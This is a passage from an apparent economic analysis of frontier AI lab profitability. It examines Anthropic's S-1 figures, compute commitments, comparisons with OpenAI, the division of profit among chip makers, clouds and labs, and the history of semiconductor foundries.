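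*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts revenue per dollar of computing at less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. The ratio covers research as well as serving, so its fall in the third quarter could have come from more expensive machines, more research or cheaper tokens. Price cuts played a fairly small part in the fall. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or 5% of that quarter's sales. But it made some of its largest cuts in September, so their full effect will come in the fourth quarter.

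Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. He also mentions claims that summer is a weak season. If he is right about quality, a few months of weaker models can slow revenue growth even at a company whose customers supposedly find it hard to leave.

### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of that to a revaluation of financing instruments, mostly agreements under which investors had paid in advance for shares.

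Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a convertible note, a loan that the investor can exchange for 1% of the company. When the company is worth $100 billion, that 1% is worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, the 1% is worth $5 billion, and the company has to record a $4 billion expense even though it has paid out no cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because the noteholder gets a $5 billion stake for $1 billion.

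This loss grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. It doesn't affect what Anthropic earns on a token, and it stops once the notes become shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. This kind of loss also made up most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, and Sacra puts the nine-month total at $6.6 billion.

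### A ledger for one model generation

Quarterly accounts compare the sales of existing models with the cost of research on models that customers can't buy yet. In its own comparisons of research and training costs, Epoch AI allows for the fact that developers spend research computing on a model several months before releasing it. To find out whether a model pays, it helps to follow one generation from the first experiments until rivals match it:

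profit on a generation = monthly serving margin × months of useful lead − selling costs − research and training cost

The useful lead is how long the model stays good enough, compared with its rivals, to hold its price. It depends on how fast rivals improve and how slowly customers switch. The research cost includes failed experiments as well as the final training run.

A hypothetical lab spends $6 billion over six months on research and training. It charges $2.50 a task, as the leading lab did in the earlier example where its model succeeded 90% of the time and the rival's 80%. Each task costs 50 cents to serve, and customers buy 600 million a month, so monthly revenue is $1.5 billion and the serving margin is $1.2 billion. Sales and administration cost another $0.2 billion a month.

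| Billions of dollars | Nine-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Serving margin at $1.2 billion a month | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Sales and administration | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Research and training | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Accounting profit | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Return on capital at 15% a year | −0.45 | −0.4 |
| Economic profit | 2.55 | −2.4 |

In the second case, the lab loses money even though its gross margin is 80% while its lead lasts. It can't make up the loss by selling the model for longer, because once the rival's success rate reaches 89%, the lab can charge at most $0.70 a task. Its serving margin then drops to $0.12 billion a month, which is less than it spends on sales and administration.

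Each month of lead contributes $1 billion after selling costs, so the lab needs a six-month lead to recover its research spending. It needs a slightly longer lead to satisfy its investors, whose money goes in over six months and comes back over the next six. That is equivalent to lending $3 billion for a year, which costs $450 million at 15%. With a lead of 6.2 months, the lab would report a profit of $200 million, but its investors would have earned about $250 million more elsewhere.

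The 15% is an assumption, but the interest rates on one deal give a lower limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company that borrowed money to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom had promised to support if Anthropic stopped paying. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that promise. Shareholders get paid after all the lenders, so they should expect more than 8.5%.

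Anthropic's first-half results give a similar break-even point. Its serving margin was about $2.3 billion a month and its other operating costs were $0.8 billion a month, which left $1.5 billion a month to pay for research. At that rate, half a year's research takes six and a half months to pay back. At the third quarter's level of sales, it would take about three months if costs stayed the same share of sales.

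Past research therefore looks cheap when revenue doubles within months, but once growth stops, the lab has to pay for a much larger research programme with no extra sales to cover it. A lab could also report a huge profit for a while by halting research and selling the spare computing to customers, but it would gradually lose the lead that supports its prices.

### From accounting profit to economic profit

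The same charge for capital can be applied to Anthropic as a whole. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. At the lenders' 8.5%, investors would need a return of about $3.0 billion a quarter. If the unspent cash earns 4% in safe investments, it brings in $1.3 billion, and the business has to earn the other $1.7 billion. The business earned about $1.4 billion in the third quarter before the donations, so Anthropic's economic profit was around minus $0.3 billion. At a required return of 15%, the economic loss would be about $2.5 billion.

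This is a harsh test of a company that recently raised most of its money and spends heavily on future products. If Anthropic had counted research as an investment and spread the cost over later sales, its profit would have been higher. But it would have had to write off that investment quickly, because customers leave a model within months.

The second quarter's $974 million operating profit still shows that a frontier lab could cover its serving costs, research and overheads from sales, at prices customers were free to refuse. But revenue rose 144% that quarter while computing costs rose only about 65%, a gap no company can keep up for long. One quarter can't show whether the profit would last if growth slowed, chips became plentiful or a rival had an equally good model.

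### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has already contracted for most of its future computing. Its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment and $900.9 billion eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the larger figure in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

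After the first year, Anthropic's computing bills up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If computing stayed at its third-quarter share of 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of roughly $200 billion a year to cover these bills. Sacra estimated its annualized revenue at $80 billion in October.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the terms of the largest cloud contracts:

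| Cloud | Minimum spending | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

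Google's and Amazon's contracts include a true-up, a payment that covers any shortfall in promised spending. If a lab has promised to spend $10 billion and uses $7 billion of computing, it still owes $3 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Sean points out that the table of obligations leaves this out, so the total could pass $1 trillion.

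Some of the other contracts are easier to leave. Either side can end Anthropic's deal for computing at SpaceX's data centres with 90 days' notice, according to Verdict (2026). Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion in total and found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. But many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice.

A fall in prices would therefore reduce revenue but leave most of the bill unchanged. If Anthropic's prices had been 30% lower in the third quarter and customers had bought the same number of tokens, revenue would have dropped by $5.1 billion, to $11.9 billion, while the computing bill stayed at $9.9 billion. The $1.4 billion earned before donations would have become a loss of $3.7 billion.

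Customers would have had to buy 43% more tokens to restore revenue. The chips could probably have produced them, since better software keeps raising their output, but Anthropic can't make customers buy more.

The commitments also affect how a lab competes on price, because a lab that must pay for its chips even when they are idle gains from selling tokens at any price above the cost of electricity. If several labs order too many chips at once, each will want to undercut the others, and token prices could fall well below what is needed to cover the full cost of the machines. If chips stay scarce, long contracts protect labs from rising rents.

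Anthropic has some protection against weak demand. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the coming year's commitments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company orders capacity for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so it could still pay if demand fell short.

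Suppliers would share the losses if that scenario proved too optimistic. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's $34.5 billion TPU lease or have the machines sold, and would then cover the supported lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion. Google gives similar support to the owners of data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack rents on Anthropic's behalf. These guarantees let Anthropic order far more computing than its own record would justify, but they don't reduce what it owes while it stays solvent.

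### OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are less detailed. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion, and as with Anthropic, most of it arose outside operations. Almost half of all OpenAI's costs, and about 81% of its cost of revenue, went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier.

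OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic spent about $2.16 per dollar in 2025. That figure comes from press reports from near the end of the year, collected by Epoch AI, which imply spending of about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. The reports put Anthropic's gross margin at 40%, with $2.7 billion spent on serving customers and $4.1 billion on training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending fell to $1.04 per dollar of revenue.

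OpenAI's losses may be heavier partly because it had around a billion users in 2025, most of whom paid nothing. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing that year to serve users and half for research. Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses, used less than a third of its computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI hasn't published accounts for 2026, so nobody outside the company can say whether it has had a profitable quarter. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year before.

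OpenAI probably still makes a loss if its spending on computing has also tripled, in line with You's estimate of the trend. Anthropic's improvement came from its revenue growing faster than its computing bill. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was fourteen times that of a year earlier, while its computing bill was not quite four times as large. In September, Parekh put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion, nearly 19 years of revenue at its August rate. Anthropic's commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at its October rate.

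### Open-weight hosts

Most independent companies that sell tokens from open-weight models don't publish accounts, so their margins have to be estimated by outsiders. The earlier estimate of Crusoe's margin was 71% at full use and 41% at half use. DeepSeek's own figures from 2025 imply a margin of 84.5% at list prices, almost the same as Anthropic's in 2026, but DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower than list prices would imply.

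A developer that gives its model away can therefore have a high serving margin on paper. Anthropic got customers to pay prices that gave it such a margin on a very large volume, for models that nobody else could sell without its permission.

Hosts also need a much lower gross margin to break even. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on research and about 30% on other operating costs, so it needed a gross margin of nearly 90% to do so. Its margin was 85%, and it lost $693 million. A host has no frontier model to train, so it could make a profit with a margin of 41% if its staff and sales cost less than 41% of revenue.

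## How profit is divided among chips, clouds, labs and applications

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing, and several of the companies behind that computing reported record profits. As a general rule, economists expect profit to go to whichever stage of a supply chain is scarce and hard to replace.

### Scarcity and complementary assets

Suppose a chip costs its owner $4 an hour to buy, house and run, and a lab can use it for an hour to produce tokens worth $10 to customers. Before the lab's other costs, $6 is left to share out, and who gets it depends on what is in short supply.

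| | Chips are scarce | Chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Many labs have equally good models | Labs outbid one another until the rent nears $10, so the chip's owner keeps almost $6 | Labs undercut one another until the tokens sell for about $4, so customers keep the $6 |
| One lab has a model nobody can match | The lab and the chip's owner bargain over the $6 | Owners undercut one another until the rent is about $4, so the lab can keep up to $6 |

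When only chips are scarce, the owner earns almost $6 in scarcity rent, a payment above cost that lasts until someone adds supply. The owner can earn it without having a better product than competitors.

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often earn less than the companies that follow them. In his account, who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to make the invention useful to customers, such as factories, distribution or repair services. An inventor can hire generic assets, such as ordinary lorries, cheaply from many suppliers. But if an asset is specialised and the invention is easy to copy, the asset's owner tends to collect the profit.

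Teece's best-known example is the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and soon lost the market. Competitors copied the machine, and hospitals needed training and maintenance, which General Electric was better able to provide. Garicano and Saa-Requejo draw a different lesson from the case. In their account, EMI spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

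Rivals match a frontier lab's new model within months of its release. The lab also needs chips and electricity to sell anything, and it needs access to business customers' records and routines to sell to them. Teece advised inventors in that position to own the specialised assets they could afford and contract for the rest. OpenAI's chip and the labs' move into applications fit this advice.

### The latest margins

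The table uses operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, including research. Gross margin leaves out research, so it makes the labs look more profitable than they are. Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, while all of Nvidia's operating expenses come to 8% of its revenue.

| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue, billions | Operating profit, billions | Operating margin | A year earlier |
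|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August to October | $115.8 | $77.5 | 67% | 63% |
| TSMC, July to September | $46.7 | $27.4 | 59% | 51% |
| SK Hynix, July to September | $78.8 | $62.8 | 80% | 47% |
| Micron, June to August | $54.2 | $43.8 | 81% | 32% |
| Amazon's cloud, July to September | $46.0 | $17.8 | 39% | 34% |
| Anthropic, July to September | $17.0 | −$0.6 | −3% | Not available |

Not all of this profit comes from AI, since TSMC and the memory makers also supply phones and computers. Hardware makers would also earn less than the table shows if chip purchases were growing more slowly. A chip maker records its whole profit when it sells a chip, but a lab earns money from that chip over several years. Nvidia reported that its revenue rose 103% in a year. If chips last five years and buyers double their purchases every year, just over half the chips in use are less than a year old. If buyers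 then went back to replacing only worn-out chips, sales would fall by about 60%.

Nvidia's strength comes from its chips, its software and the large share of the world's supply it has reserved. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A rival with an equally good design could struggle to get it made. But Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter.

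All the major designers of AI chips now depend on one TSMC manufacturing process, N3. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI chips will take 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. TSMC's operating margin rose from 50.6% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 58.7% a year later (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Its gross margin fell slightly between the second and third quarters of 2026 because it was shipping more of its newest chips (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*).

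TSMC could probably charge much more. Nishball and colleagues think it avoids raising prices sharply during shortages to keep customers' goodwill and protect its profits in the next slump. They expect it to ask for longer contracts and advance payments instead.

Memory is the nearest thing to a commodity in the chain. A few companies make it to common standards, and in 2023 both SK Hynix and Micron lost money. Three years later, both had operating margins of about 80%. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that figure for SK Hynix and says the company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix told analysts that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Fourteen customers have signed contracts, typically for five years, that cover more than half its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The contracts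 set a price range and require deposits, so SK Hynix would keep some of the extra profit if the shortage ended early.

Micron's figures are similar, with an operating margin of 80.7% (박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes Micron's 87% gross margin to rising prices. Even on consumer memory, its margin is 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. A commodity such as memory can evidently be very profitable for a while, so Anthropic's 85% gross margin doesn't prove that its tokens aren't a commodity.

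Electricity costs little compared with the value a lab can get from it. One of Nvidia's new Rubin chips draws about 2.3 kilowatts, which costs 18 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a cloud has to charge at least $4.92 an hour for the chip. A lab short of power would pay several times the usual rate, but generators sell much of their output at regulated prices or under long contracts, so they collect only part of that value. Investors still expect generators and their suppliers to do well. In 2024 shares in the generator Vistra rose 265%, and shares in GE Vernova, which makes turbines, rose 146%. Share prices are weaker evidence than margins, though, because they reflect expectations of future profits.

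Cloud companies own the buildings and machines, and already have contracts with most large businesses. Amazon's cloud earned $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, but Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more in the past twelve months than its operations brought in, mostly because of AI investment (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). Google's cloud sales grew 103% (Haranas, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, 2026). For smaller specialised clouds, Nishball and colleagues estimate that a new project typically returns about 15.6% a year, which is respectable but far below a monopoly profit.

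Clouds and labs are becoming harder to tell apart. In the third quarter, Anthropic and SpaceX entered the research firm Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

Application firms are the hardest to assess because many of the new ones are private and publish little about their profits. Their scarce assets are their customers' documents, permissions and habits. Microsoft has many of these and can change the model behind its products. A young company that resells a lab's model has fewer.

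### Where one customer dollar goes

Following a customer's dollar through the chain avoids the timing problem in the quarterly accounts, because the rent a lab pays for hardware spreads the cost over the years the hardware is used. The first four rows below come from Anthropic's third-quarter figures. The rest rely on assumptions about how the computing bill is divided.

| Share of one dollar paid to Anthropic | Cents | Basis |
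|---|---|---|
| Staff, sales and other costs | 33 | Remainder of the reported figures |
| Charge for matching employees' donations | 12 | Reported |
| Anthropic's operating result | −3 | Reported |
| Computing and infrastructure | 58 | Reported |
| *of which* the cloud's profit | 22 | Estimated from the margin of Amazon's whole cloud |
| *of which* power, buildings and the cloud's staff | 9 | Assumed to be a quarter of the cloud's costs |
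| *of which* the chip designer's profit | 18 | Estimated from Nvidia's operating margin |
| *of which* the chip designer's research and administration | 2 | Estimated from Nvidia's accounts |
| *of which* foundry, memory and assembly | 7 | Estimated from Nvidia's gross margin |

If the foundry and memory makers received all of the last 7 cents, they would keep 4 or 5 cents as profit at their current margins. On this estimate, the suppliers together earn about 45 cents from each dollar. Anthropic loses 3 cents, or earns about 8 cents if the donations are excluded.

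The estimate probably overstates the suppliers' share. Amazon's cloud margin includes older services that may be more profitable than renting out AI chips. Anthropic also uses many Google and Amazon chips, which cost less than Nvidia's, and the cloud that designed them keeps more of the profit. If the clouds and chip designers earned only half the assumed amounts, they would earn 20 cents instead of 40, still well above the 8 cents Anthropic earned before donations.

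### The case that profit has moved to the labs

By contrast, Nishball and colleagues argued in May 2026 that suppliers had taken nearly all the profit from AI between 2023 and 2025, but that the labs were now taking most of the new gains. From December 2025, agents could do work for a few dollars that would have cost thousands in staff time. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year. Over roughly the same period, newer chips and software made tokens far cheaper to produce, while Nvidia and TSMC barely changed their prices.

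Anthropic's estimated margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% in the first four months of 2026. At 38%, each dollar spent on serving customers brings in $1.61 in revenue, and at 70% it brings in $3.33.

A cloud that rents out Nvidia's Rubin chip for $4.92 an hour on a five-year lease earns the usual 15.6% return. At the previous generation's price per unit of arithmetic, the chip would rent for $12.25 an hour. The $7.33 difference goes to whoever has the bargaining power. At current prices, Nvidia leaves most of it to the clouds, the labs and their customers. Nishball and colleagues calculate that Nvidia could raise server prices by about 40% and still offer customers a better deal than before. They suggest that it holds back because competition authorities are watching and because higher prices would drive customers to other chips.

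There are two arguments that rivals won't compete the labs' profit away. The first is that open-weight models are noticeably worse at real office work, so they put little pressure on the best closed models. The second is that no lab has enough chips to serve everyone, so none gains much by undercutting the others. Edgeworth raised the same objection to Bertrand's theory of price competition.

Their account of margins has held up better than their account of prices. Anthropic's reported gross margin for the first half was higher than their estimate, and Nvidia's has hardly moved since. But they wrote that agents had "permanently increased the market-clearing price per token", and by October the average price that Ramp's customers paid had fallen 48% from its peak. More caching explains part of the fall. OpenAI's 80% price cut on Luna is harder to reconcile with their argument, because DeepSeek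 was selling a comparable open-weight model for less.

They also underestimated how much profit suppliers could still take. Memory prices had already risen sixfold in a year when they wrote, and the memory makers' margins kept climbing. TSMC's margin also widened over the year, without a dramatic price rise. Their claim that labs were "capturing all the value" can only be true of the most recent gains, since Nvidia's operating profit in the quarter to July was more than five times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

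### The case for chips and implementation

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who also wrote in May, see the labs as squeezed between customers who can switch at once and suppliers who each dominate their own stage of the supply chain. In their comparison, MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. If the labs raised prices much further, more customers would settle for the cheaper model. The labs also can't save money by halting research, and the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite.

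Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain the shortage much as Nishball and colleagues do. Nvidia and TSMC want the market to grow, so they ration their products instead of raising prices until demand matches supply. As a result, the shadow price of computing (what one more unit would be worth to a buyer) is far above the price in existing contracts. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that the rents go to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers.

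When chips are rationed below the market price, as Nishball and colleagues describe, the buyers who get them keep the difference. If a lab has a contract for chips at $5 an hour and another hour of the same chip is worth $10, the lab gains $5 an hour until the contract ends. CoreWeave's steep price increases at renewal fit Garicano and Saa-Requejo's view that suppliers will eventually collect more of that gain.

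They also expect profit at the other end of the chain, among organisations that rebuild their work around AI. A tax authority, for example, could already use existing models to flag suspicious returns. But it must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps little with either. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on digital hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in.

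In Teece's terms, an organisation's authority, data and working routines are complementary assets that nobody can buy ready-made, but they don't guarantee lasting profit. An insurer that cuts its costs with AI earns more for a time, but once its competitors do the same, premiums fall and policyholders get the saving. The lasting gains should go to companies that have little competition or whose competitors are slow to copy them.

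Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow one exception. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. Labs might build a similar advantage in coding. In most other industries, the useful data stays with the customers.

### Alliances of clouds and labs

Mihir Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025) treats a cloud and its partner lab as one competitor. In this view, it doesn't matter which of the two earns the profit. Microsoft could lose money on the computing it provides to OpenAI and recover it from customers who moved the rest of their software to its cloud. Kshirsagar directs Princeton's technology policy clinic and worked with Felix Chen on *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*.

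Kshirsagar's argument starts with depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads a machine's purchase price over its working life. He thinks AI chips last one to three years but that companies spread their cost over five or six. He takes Microsoft's spending of $80 billion a year and assumes that half goes on computing hardware. Spreading that half over three years gives a charge of about $13 billion a year, and spreading it over six years gives half as much. The longer schedule makes yearly profit look about $6.5 billion higher, which helps a cloud company raise money and support its partner's low prices while customers are choosing a supplier.

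If chips lasted half as long as assumed in the accounts, the yearly hardware cost within Anthropic's computing bill would rise from 27 to 53 cents of the customer's dollar, and the cloud's profit of 22 cents would become a loss of about 4 cents.

Old chips have held their value better than Kshirsagar expected. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and Nishball and colleagues found that rents for it on one-year contracts had risen 40% since October 2025. But rents rose during a shortage, and a cloud might struggle to rent out its older chips if newer ones became plentiful.

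The alliances have also loosened since he wrote. When Microsoft wanted a better agent for office work, it added Anthropic's model and kept the customers. That suggests the cloud holds the customer relationship on its own and can switch labs, so the advantage belongs to Microsoft rather than to an alliance.

Each account makes a prediction that the other two don't:

| Account | Its distinctive prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
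|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | Labs keep high serving margins even if Nvidia raises its prices | High margins through June, but Nvidia has not yet made a large increase |
| Garicano and Saa-Requejo | Organisations that adopt AI well earn more than those that merely use the newest model | Individual cases, with no broad comparison |
| Kshirsagar | Customers stay with an alliance even when a better or cheaper model exists outside it | Weak, since labs now sell through several clouds |

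### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppliers also own parts of the labs, which makes the split harder to measure. In circular finance, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. Kshirsagar describes an example from 2025. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a stake worth about $3 billion, and CoreWeave had bought roughly $7.5 billion of Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave then signed contracts worth $22.4 billion to supply computing to OpenAI. Nvidia had already invested in OpenAI, and in September 2025 it announced a further $100 billion commitment.

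A chip maker's reported profit can mislead when it invests in its own customers. Suppose a chip maker with a 75% gross margin invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips. In effect, the lab has paid for the chips with $10 billion of its shares. Those shares entitle the chip maker to part of the lab's future profit, but if the lab fails and they become worthless, the chip maker will have lost $2.5 billion on a deal it reported as profitable.

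When chips are scarce, the arrangement costs the supplier more than that, because it gives up the $10 billion in cash that another customer would have paid for the same chips. A supplier with a long queue of paying customers is therefore making a real investment, whereas one with idle factories may be funding its own sales.

Kshirsagar compares Nvidia with Lucent, which lent telephone companies $8.1 billion to buy its equipment in the late 1990s, equal to 24% of its revenue. Many of its borrowers failed, and Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion. In 2025 Nvidia's investments and promises came to about $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue. Most of that was an announced commitment to OpenAI that Nvidia had not yet paid. At Nvidia's autumn 2026 sales rate, the same sum would be about 24% of a year's revenue, but Nvidia has made new investments since.

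An AI collapse would probably help newcomers less than the telecom bust did. After that bust, new companies bought bankrupt operators' fibre cheaply and used it for decades. Kshirsagar points out that a three-year-old AI chip, by contrast, is a poor basis for competing with companies that run the latest ones.

Cloud companies that own stakes in labs also share in the labs' profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic, while its cloud business earned an operating profit of $11.4 billion. If Anthropic becomes very profitable, Amazon will receive some of the money as a shareholder, in addition to what Anthropic pays it for cloud services. Labs could therefore earn lasting economic profit, but much of it could belong to their suppliers.

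### Hosts of open-weight models

Companies that host open-weight models, such as Fireworks and Baseten, come closest to producing tokens as a commodity. They can't charge for the model itself, and they buy or rent chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

Nishball and colleagues reported in May that margins at Fireworks, Baseten and Fal were widening while their revenue grew very fast. By the reasoning in the first table, though, hosts like these should earn almost nothing beyond their costs, because competition passes the gains to customers when chips are plentiful and chip owners raise the rent when chips are scarce.

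The timing of hosts' costs probably explains much of this. A host that signed a lease before rents rose keeps the difference until the lease ends. Better software cuts a host's costs at once, but the host's prices fall only when a competitor with the same software has enough chips to take its customers. Some buyers also pay for help adapting a model to their data.

When Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December 2026, it gave up being the model's only seller, but it can still earn money from customers who run Ergo on its cloud. Free models attract paying customers to companies that own scarce machines. This helps explain why Nvidia has agreed, as secwatch.observer reports, to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open-weight models.

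The hosts' margins also give a rough idea of how much more Anthropic charges than a host would for the same computing. At a gross margin of 85%, Anthropic spends 15 cents to serve a dollar's worth of tokens. At Crusoe's estimated margins of 41% to 71%, a host would sell that computing for 25 to 52 cents. Customers pay Anthropic the remaining 48 to 75 cents because of its better model, its products and their reluctance to switch. The comparison relies on one host's list prices from early 2026, and hosts that give large discounts earn less.

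That premium has to pay for Anthropic's research, which costs about 60 cents of each dollar. At the upper end of the range, the premium covers the research and leaves 15 cents for other costs, but at the lower end it falls short.

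## What the chip industry's history shows

Anthropic has to pay for its next model from what it earns on the current one. Chip makers have worked this way for decades, because each generation of chips needs a more expensive factory than the last. Supporters and sceptics of the integration prediction can both point to Intel. It designed and manufactured its own processors and for years earned far more from them than its rivals earned from theirs, but it lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC, a company that makes only other firms' designs.

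### How design and manufacture separated

In the industry's early decades, Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and IBM designed chips and made them in their own factories. These integrated device manufacturers could adjust their manufacturing process to a new processor while still designing it, and they had no outside supplier to bargain with.

Rising factory costs undermined this arrangement. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a study by the think tank ICLE, puts the cost of a leading factory at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, billions by the early 2000s and $10 billion to $20 billion or more in the mid-2020s. That means the cost doubled about every five years. The newest type of machine for printing circuits onto silicon costs more than $400 million. ICLE argues against antitrust action in the chip industry and judges TSMC generously, but its cost figures don't depend on those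 views.

Engineers who wanted to start their own design firms couldn't raise the money for a factory. In the early 1980s large manufacturers began selling their spare capacity, but they made their own chips first and might copy a customer's ideas. Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 to manufacture only other firms' designs. Since it sold no chips of its own, customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor.

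### Why foundries gained the advantage

A foundry can fill its factory with many customers' orders. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 400,000 wafers a year. If it runs full, the building cost is $10,000 per wafer. At 60% of capacity, it is $16,667. An integrated firm depends on demand for its own products, which can be uneven. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel can't make enough server processors but expects weak demand for PC chips to last into 2027. TSMC's customers sell phones, cars and data-centre equipment, and demand for all of these rarely falls at the same time.

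Volume also teaches a factory to waste less. Tiny defects ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and the share that works is called the yield. In a simple standard model,

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips work, and at 0.05, 67% work. If a $20,000 wafer holds 60 such chips, halving the defects cuts the cost of a working chip from $741 to $500. Engineers find the causes of defects by processing wafers and examining the failures, so those at the factory with the most orders tend to find them fastest.

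Separating design from manufacture also used to make coordination harder. Foundries reduced the difficulty by publishing process design kits, which specify what a particular factory can make without revealing how. Software companies standardised the tools for drawing circuits. Anyone with a kit could then get much of the benefit that an integrated firm had gained from employing both groups of engineers.

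Specialising didn't remove the risk. TSMC has spent 30% to 50% of its revenue on factories and equipment in most years since 2009. When Apple asked it in 2010 to make iPhone processors, Chang agreed to take only half the order. Even so, TSMC borrowed $7 billion, invested $9 billion and had 6,000 people work around the clock to prepare a factory in eleven months. In 2026 it plans to spend $64 billion and is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, instead of its usual four or five, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

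### Intel's lead and how it lost it

Integration was still profitable in 2010, when Intel reported an operating profit of $15.9 billion on revenue of $43.6 billion and a gross margin of 66%. Intel's *CFO Commentary on Fourth-Quarter and Full Year 2010 Results* attributes these results to record volumes, higher selling prices and Intel's lowest unit cost to date. Designing chips and manufacturing processes together helped to lower that cost and keep Intel's technology ahead. In 2012 Intel began selling processors with upright, three-dimensional transistors, about three years before TSMC made chips with them.

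But joint design doesn't explain the high prices. Most PC software ran only on Intel's type of processor, and AMD was the only serious alternative supplier. AMD also designed and made its own chips, but it lost more than $3 billion in each of 2007 and 2008 while Intel stayed profitable. The losses came partly from writing down the value of an acquisition. In 2009 AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries.

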